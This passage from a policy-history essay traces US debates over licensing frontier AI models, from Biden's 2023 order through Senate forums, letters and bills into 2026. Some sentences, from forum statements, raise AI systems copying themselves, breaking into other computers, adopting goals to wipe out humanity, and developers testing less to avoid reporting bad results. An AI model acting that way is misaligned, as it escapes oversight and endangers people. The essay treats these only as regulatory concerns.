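### What Biden could not do without Congress

Only Congress could have created the agency that Altman had asked for, and no existing law set up a licensing system for AI models. The missing licence therefore does not show that Washington had lost interest by October.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. His lawyers could argue that this covered test results from a model that might help build weapons. Using the same law to make every frontier developer apply for permission would have been much riskier. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress,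 and companies would have cited that case against a licensing system created by executive order.

A president who wanted to stop one particular model might have tried to use export controls or emergency powers, but supporters of licensing wanted a standing system with published criteria, hearings and a right of appeal. Biden also could not have given a new agency its own budget or created new penalties for releasing a model without a licence. Any later president could cancel what he ordered, and in January 2025 President Trump cancelled Biden's entire executive order on AI.

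The administration had not led anyone to expect a licensing requirement in the order. Ten days before Biden signed it, Covington reported that he planned to address AI risks "under existing law". He is not known to have endorsed licensing earlier in the year, so the order was not a retreat from a known position. We would expect an order that required reports but not licences whether or not he wanted licensing.

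The order could have helped a later licensing bill. Blumenthal and Hawley had never said how powerful a model had to be before its developer needed a licence, and the government had now set a provisional threshold. The reports would also have shown a future regulator which companies were close to that threshold. But a senator unsure about licensing could now say that the government was already watching the most powerful models and that Congress should first see how that worked.

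Biden asked Congress for legislation when he signed the order, but the law the White House singled out in its announcement was about data privacy.

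## What changed in Washington after Altman was fired?

Public support for licensing did not collapse after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. In the first two weeks, most people quoted by reporters saw the crisis either as a reason for Congress to act or as irrelevant to its work. Five months after the firing, four more senators proposed licences for frontier models. Licensing did lose support in 2024, when House Republicans ruled it out and the Senate's negotiators settled for smaller bills. None of these politicians is known to have cited the board crisis as a reason.

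### The first two weeks

On 21 November, while Altman's return was still uncertain, Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had previously worried that Congress would overreach, told Axios that he saw more need than ever for Congress to set "some rules of the road" for AI. He did not mention licences, but his response was the opposite of what the backlash explanation would predict.

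A Democratic staff member told Axios that Altman had "set the tone" for regulating AI but that his departure would not change their work. The staffer said they wrote policy about companies' products and expected another company to "become the poster child". If this attitude was common, the crisis did little to strengthen or weaken support for licensing. This is the view of only one anonymous aide, though, and the article quotes no Republicans, whose votes licensing needed most.

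The best evidence from a Republican is an interview Todd Young gave on 28 November, eleven days after the firing. According to MeriTalk, he said existing law already covered much of what AI required and that individual agencies needed more expertise. He had said much the same in August. Young also thought there were enough "so-called doomsday scenarios" to warrant serious attention, and that governments could reduce these risks as they had with nuclear technology. So he was still sceptical of a new regulator, but he also still took extreme risks seriously.

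The crisis could have hurt licensing in a different way, by drawing attention to Microsoft's power. When Axios published its article, Altman was due to join Microsoft. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, said the move "cements concentration" and would change how people received Altman's message. Senators who already suspected that licences would protect big companies might have become more suspicious. But Altman returned to OpenAI within days, and the worry about Microsoft's power had nothing to do with the conduct of safety advocates.

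Other coverage mostly linked the firing to a need for rules. Fox News' *Congress AI concerns would make Orwell blush, after Sam Altman's testimony* noted that Congress had done little to pass AI regulation. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* reported that the five days of chaos exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's self-governance that worried supporters of regulation. Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) reported that lawmakers and experts saw a need for strict rules, but they were discussing the European Union's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After ChatGPT, Washington Still Working Out its Relationship to AI* (2023) reported that experts at a Washington event on the day Altman returned still could not tell which approach the government would take.

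These reactions are a biased sample. People who answer a reporter's call about a crisis at an AI company probably already want AI rules, and a senator who quietly lost interest that week would have left no record. The reactions show that the crisis gave supporters of regulation a new argument, but not that it won them any votes.

### The forum on extreme risks

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held his AI Insight Forum on extreme risks on 6 December, nineteen days after the firing. The timing was a coincidence, since he had listed the subject in June. But if the crisis had discredited the people who feared an AI catastrophe, the forum gave their opponents an ideal opportunity to tell him so.

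The day before, Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) reported a common complaint that doomsday talk distracted from nearer risks or was a scare tactic to entrench big companies. Both criticisms were already familiar before the firing. Hodan Omaar, who had criticised licensing on the day Altman proposed it, was a guest and wanted policymakers to stay "clear-eyed".

The 17 guests spent an hour on risks and another on solutions, according to Miller. Schumer began by giving each of them thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities that artificial general intelligence would end in disaster or turn out well. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, put his p(doom) in double digits. Stuart Russell rejected the question because he thought the outcome depended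 on what people decided to do. He noticed that almost all the guests who answered zero had a financial interest in AI.

Three of the guests asked for licences, or something very close to them, in their written statements. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, wanted the government to authorise a very powerful system only if its developer had shown with scientific evidence that it would be safe enough. He compared this to requiring drug makers to prove that a new drug is safe. A regulator, not a company's chief executive, would decide whether the developer could publish a powerful model's weights, and would also hold an off-switch.

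Bengio, one of the best-known advocates of licensing, wanted rules at least as strict after the firing as before it. In July he told Blumenthal's subcommittee that people and organisations should be licensed. In December he called for each dangerous system to require permission, both before full training and before deployment.

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, also wanted developers to prove to regulators that their systems were safe before release. He conceded that "safe" was too vague for a law and suggested requiring, as a minimum, proof that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. He would also require every copy of an open model to register itself and contain code that let the regulator shut it down. It is hard to see how this could work, since people who download an open model can modify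 it.

Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, asked for a new office with the power to license frontier development. Until it existed, he wanted companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, a testing body the Commerce Department had just announced. Under his proposal, the institute could stop development in a national security emergency. Bourgon also pointed out that President Biden's executive order required developers to report the results of any safety tests they ran but did not clearly require them to run any, so a company might avoid reporting bad results by testing less.

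Ng was one of two guests who argued against licences. In *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, he repeated his October charge that large companies wanted licensing rules to "pull up the ladder" behind them. He compared regulating large models to regulating powerful electric motors. A small motor can also go into a dangerous medical device, so he thought the government should regulate the device. He did want more transparency from AI companies with many users, and more money for agencies to study the risks.

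Ng also tried to show how small the risk of extinction might be. He guessed that there was less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leading AI system adopting a goal that involved wiping out humanity, a 1 in 100 chance that other AI systems would fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and a 1 in 100 chance that it would gain the means to succeed. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million over a century. He called the estimate hypothetical, and it depends heavily on his guesses. For example, if the leading systems shared a flaw, they would be much less likely to stop one another.

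Martin Casado, a partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm, argued that large companies would exploit licensing to sideline start-ups, and that heavy regulation could hand America's lead in AI to China (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). He complained of "AI Doomerism" and claimed that the industry had solved the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, another guest, said that reverse engineering these models was a very difficult problem on which researchers were making progress.

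The two AI companies that spoke most about catastrophe did not ask for licences. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) described how OpenAI planned to test its own models for dangers such as help with weapons, and to set thresholds for changing its security and deployment procedures. Mądry did not discuss what the government should require. This differed greatly from OpenAI's June proposal, but Altman had told executives in November, before he was fired, that heavy regulation could wait.

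*Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) presented Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype for later regulation. Under the policy, the company must pause training if its models become more powerful than its safety measures can handle. Anthropic had adopted it in September, two months before the firing. Kaplan asked for less than Dario Amodei, who in July had wanted compulsory tests before release. But the statement was mainly about Anthropic's research, so it doesn't show that the company had changed its mind about the law.

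None of these seven statements mentions the board crisis. Bourgon argued that the money at stake made voluntary commitments too weak, and he could have pointed out that OpenAI's investors and staff had just defeated its board. Casado could have cited the crisis as an example of what happens when people afraid of AI control a company. Perhaps they were being polite, since OpenAI's head of preparedness was also a guest, and somebody may have raised the crisis in the closed meeting. But in writing, both sides made essentially the same case as before the firing.

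Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the theory that AI companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. The rejection cannot have been unanimous, since Ng and Casado had both made versions of this accusation in writing. People may also have rejected the theory without supporting licensing. Still, advocates of strict rules were clearly not isolated there.

The charge of regulatory capture remained popular elsewhere. On 5 December IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, and IBM's head of government affairs accused rivals of "a classic regulatory capture approach". *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) also reported that Meta's Yann LeCun had accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" that autumn. IBM had been attacking licensing since July, so the alliance continued an existing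 dispute about open models.

Apart from the four hosts, Miller listed only two senators at the discussion, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, both Democrats. Five attended the forum on national security later that day. None of the known supporters of licensing came to the discussion, but none had attended the two sessions on 8 November either, so the low turnout is weak evidence that senators had lost interest in extreme risk. Miller also described the room as more crowded than usual with guests and congressional staff.

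In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that "we must create and enforce guardrails" against long-term risks as well as bias and misinformation. He also wanted the government to support alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He did not mention licences, but he had rarely mentioned them at the earlier forums. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, Young wanted a way to measure the many levels of risk between doomsday and no doomsday. A licensing agency would have needed such a measure, but so would almost any other system of AI rules.

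### Public opinion

Public concern about AI hardly changed. The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Of the 11,201 people surveyed in July and August 2023, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, as were 51 per cent of the 5,410 surveyed in August 2024.

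The 2024 survey also found that 58 per cent of respondents worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. Neither question mentioned licences, and someone who only wanted a ban on fake election videos could have given the same answer. Still, the polls make it unlikely that voters had turned against AI regulation and led Congress to do the same.

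### Smaller bills in January 2024

When the last forum ended on 6 December, Schumer was still promising "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation", though he admitted this was exceedingly ambitious, according to *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023). By 24 January the plan had shrunk, and Young told a Washington audience it was "fair to say" that the Senate would produce several AI bills rather than one major bill (The Washington Times, 2024).

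The change announced in January came within ten weeks of the firing, which fits the backlash explanation, but it mostly confirmed what Schumer and Young already expected. Schumer had said in June that committees would remain central, and Young had predicted in August that there would be no sweeping law. Young said the four hosts did not want to duplicate or replace other senators' work, and he expected committees to hold hearings and send their own bills to the floor.

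Splitting AI legislation into several smaller bills did not necessarily hurt licensing's chances. A comprehensive package would have needed Schumer's whole coalition to agree on whether to include licences, while Blumenthal and Hawley could introduce a separate bill on their own. But a separate licensing bill would have to compete for floor time with easier subjects such as AI in elections, an urgent concern for several senators, who faced a deadline in November.

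### The reported Young-Cantwell licensing plan

In April, Young briefly appeared to have become a supporter of licensing. IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for 'advanced' AI systems* (2024), dated 18 April, summarized a POLITICO report that he and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, planned a bill to license the deployment of "advanced" AI models. Their support would have been valuable because Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee, which was the committee most likely to handle the bill, and Young was Schumer's Republican partner.

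The bill they introduced that day, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), was meant to establish AI standards and evaluation tools and to support research. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, it would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law and asked it to develop voluntary standards. It would also have created testing facilities with the national laboratories, offered prizes for research, and required the government to identify regulations that held back AI innovation. The announcement does not mention a licence.

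The R Street Institute, which would have objected to a licensing requirement, described the bill as based on voluntary standards. It was pleased that most of the major new AI bills that spring avoided licensing.

It is unclear what happened to the licensing plan. POLITICO may have been describing an earlier draft or a separate bill. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised POLITICO's report next to one about a group of senators who did propose licences, so somebody may have confused the two. If Young and Cantwell dropped licensing from their bill, that would be a retreat, but it would have come in the spring of 2024, and neither is known to have connected it with OpenAI.

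Three of the seven eventual sponsors of the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act had already chosen a lighter approach. Roger Wicker, John Hickenlooper and Ben Ray Luján had sponsored John Thune's self-certification bill two days before Altman was fired. The Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the Innovation Act on 31 July 2024, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). It approved Thune's bill the same day.

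### Four more senators propose licences

The clearest evidence against a collapse in support is a letter dated 16 April 2024 from four senators who had not previously called for AI licences. They were the Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, the Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sat with the Democrats. They told Schumer and his co-hosts that any comprehensive AI framework should also guard against catastrophic risks (U.S. Senate, 2024).

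The four senators proposed that developers of the most powerful future models undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence before releasing them. Unlike the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, their plan answered several objections raised in 2023.

| | Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Romney, Reed, Moran and King, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models like GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or meant for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work |
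| Dangers considered | A wide range | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats |
| Duty before training | None stated | Notify the government |
| Condition for a licence | Registering information and running four safety programmes | Sufficient safeguards against the four threats |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Allowed if the risk is low |
| Who would enforce it | A new independent body | An interagency body, the Commerce or Energy Department, or a new agency |

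The four senators wanted a much narrower licence than Blumenthal and Hawley did, but one that would be harder to get. The government would judge the safeguards in the model itself, so a company could not qualify just by having a testing programme. Riskier models might get a licence only for limited public use or for customers the developer had vetted. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would also have to check their customers and report the largest purchases.

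The senators took their threshold from Biden's executive order, so the order did end up helping a licensing proposal.

Romney and his colleagues were cautious. They called their plan a "potential framework", said Congress should consider it, and described the letter as an attempt to start a dialogue. They had no bill text, and they wanted to ensure new rules would not keep out new companies. But they used the word "license" for the permission a developer would need before release, a firmer commitment than Hawley had made when Axios reported in July 2023 that licensing was gaining support.

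With Blumenthal, Hawley, Graham and Welch, that made eight senators who had called for licences for AI itself, twice as many as before the firing. Four of the eight were Republicans. Eight was still far short of 60 votes, but if the backlash explanation were right, the number should have fallen.

The senators' footnotes suggest that this work began soon after the crisis. Somebody consulted a RAND Corporation study of AI and biological attacks on 18 December 2023, and many of the other sources in February. The senators also cited a statement that the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande submitted to the 6 December forum. They supported their case with warnings from the Defense Department, the FBI, the British government and witnesses at two hearings in September 2023, but did not mention OpenAI's board.

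In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. The session of Congress was almost over, and Romney was about to retire.

### The Senate roadmap and the House Republicans

Schumer and his three co-hosts published their roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. They left most of the bill-writing to the committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*. They endorsed spending $32 billion a year on non-defence AI work and asked committees to work out when the government should require tests of the most powerful models before deployment.

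The roadmap disappointed supporters of licensing, who had waited through nine forums for a recommendation. The Future of Life Institute worried that leaving the policy to committees would delay a law until it was too late. It still wanted Congress to require licences, audits and tests for the most advanced general-purpose systems, as its president Max Tegmark had in October. But the four senators who wrote the roadmap had not dropped their support for licences, because none of them had clearly endorsed licences in 2023.

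In June, House Republicans rejected licensing. Majority Leader Steve Scalise met committee chairs and Republican members of the House's AI working group to discuss their approach. Axios reported, citing a person in the room, that House Republicans would not support bills that created agencies, required licences, spent money on research and development, helped people sue AI developers, or burdened new developers.

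This list was too broad to be mostly a reaction against safety advocates. Research funding had been the least controversial proposal at Schumer's forums, and the lawyers who might sue AI companies had no connection with effective altruism. The Republican House speaker had already opposed a new agency in September 2023. The simplest explanation is that House Republican leaders disliked federal intervention in AI and became more explicit about it once the Senate had published its plans.

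Ted Lieu, a Democrat who led the House task force on AI with Jay Obernolte, did not share Scalise's view. He said the task force's members from both parties agreed on encouraging innovation while reducing AI's potential for harm, and he was surprised by how unfamiliar Scalise was with their work. But his complaint had little to do with licences, and Scalise had far more influence over what reached the House floor.

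Young told Axios that he and Scalise agreed on "no new bureaucratic agency, no heavy-handed licensing regime". He added that everything with a chance of advancing in the Senate that year was consistent with these views. Two months after the report that he would propose licences himself, he was treating them as having no chance of passing and possibly as a bad idea.

Seven months after the firing, Blumenthal and Hawley, the sponsors of the best-known licensing proposal, still supported it. Blumenthal said they would probably introduce their framework, including licensing, within a couple of months, and that they had been talking to IBM about how regulation might work. Hawley warned against repeating the mistakes Congress had made with social media. The senators had already missed Blumenthal's original deadline by half a year, and they also missed the new one.

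### Other causes of the decline

The 2024 election explains the failure of AI legislation in general better than it explains the failure of licensing. Axios reported in June that both parties had less reason to cooperate as the election approached, because each wanted to accuse the other of holding up progress. R Street had also warned that time was running out, and thought an ambitious bill was less likely to pass than a narrow one. Licensing needed more drafting, more money and more Republican votes than most AI proposals, so the lack of time hurt it most. But Young and Scalise said they opposed licences on principle, which the election doesn't explain.

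Competition with China gave opponents of licensing a stronger argument. Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the software company Palantir who supported Donald Trump's campaign, told Axios that national security and competition were becoming the organising principles of Republican AI policy. He said that requiring developers to get the government's permission would inevitably slow them down. Marco Rubio had made a similar objection in September 2023, before the crisis.

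National security could also be a reason for licences, as Romney's group showed by concentrating on weapons. The same senators insisted that American companies keep their lead over foreign adversaries. Republicans seem to have changed how they balanced these concerns during 2024, and most of those with influence over AI policy gave more weight to speed.

Lobbying probably also contributed. IBM had contacts with Obernolte and was talking to Blumenthal by June 2024, but nobody has shown that the company persuaded Blumenthal to weaken or delay his bill.

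The firing may still have weakened support for licensing in ways no one stated publicly. A staff member who thought the board had behaved foolishly might have stopped returning calls from safety groups without saying why. But what politicians said directly supports the other causes, and anyone arguing that there was a backlash has to explain why four senators came out in favor of licensing while it was supposedly happening.

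### From licences to compulsory testing

Altman himself stopped supporting licensing after Trump returned to office. On 8 May 2025, almost two years after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, he testified to its Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz now chaired. Asked about the idea, he said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology.

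Altman's testimony reversed his position of May 2023, but he had begun to narrow his request before the firing. By 2025, the administration he addressed wanted faster AI development. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute that year to reflect a move away from safety, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). This political change explains Altman's testimony better than his dispute with the board, most of whose members had left eighteen months earlier.

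In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal finally introduced a bill on advanced AI, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have required developers to submit their most powerful systems to an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them, and developers that did not comply could have been fined at least $1 million a day. The department would later have proposed a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

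This was softer than a licence, since a developer could comply without getting a good result. It is the clearest case of the same two senators asking for less than they had in 2023, although the bill had legislative text and enforceable penalties, which their one-page framework did not. But Blumenthal was still planning a licensing bill in June 2024, so they must have changed course at least seven months after the crisis.

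By late 2026 the federal government was blocking some models without a licensing law. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that this was licensing in practice. However, a June executive order had created only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

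Licensing had also returned to Congress. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It was one of three major proposals to let a Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models. As of 4 December 2026, none was law.
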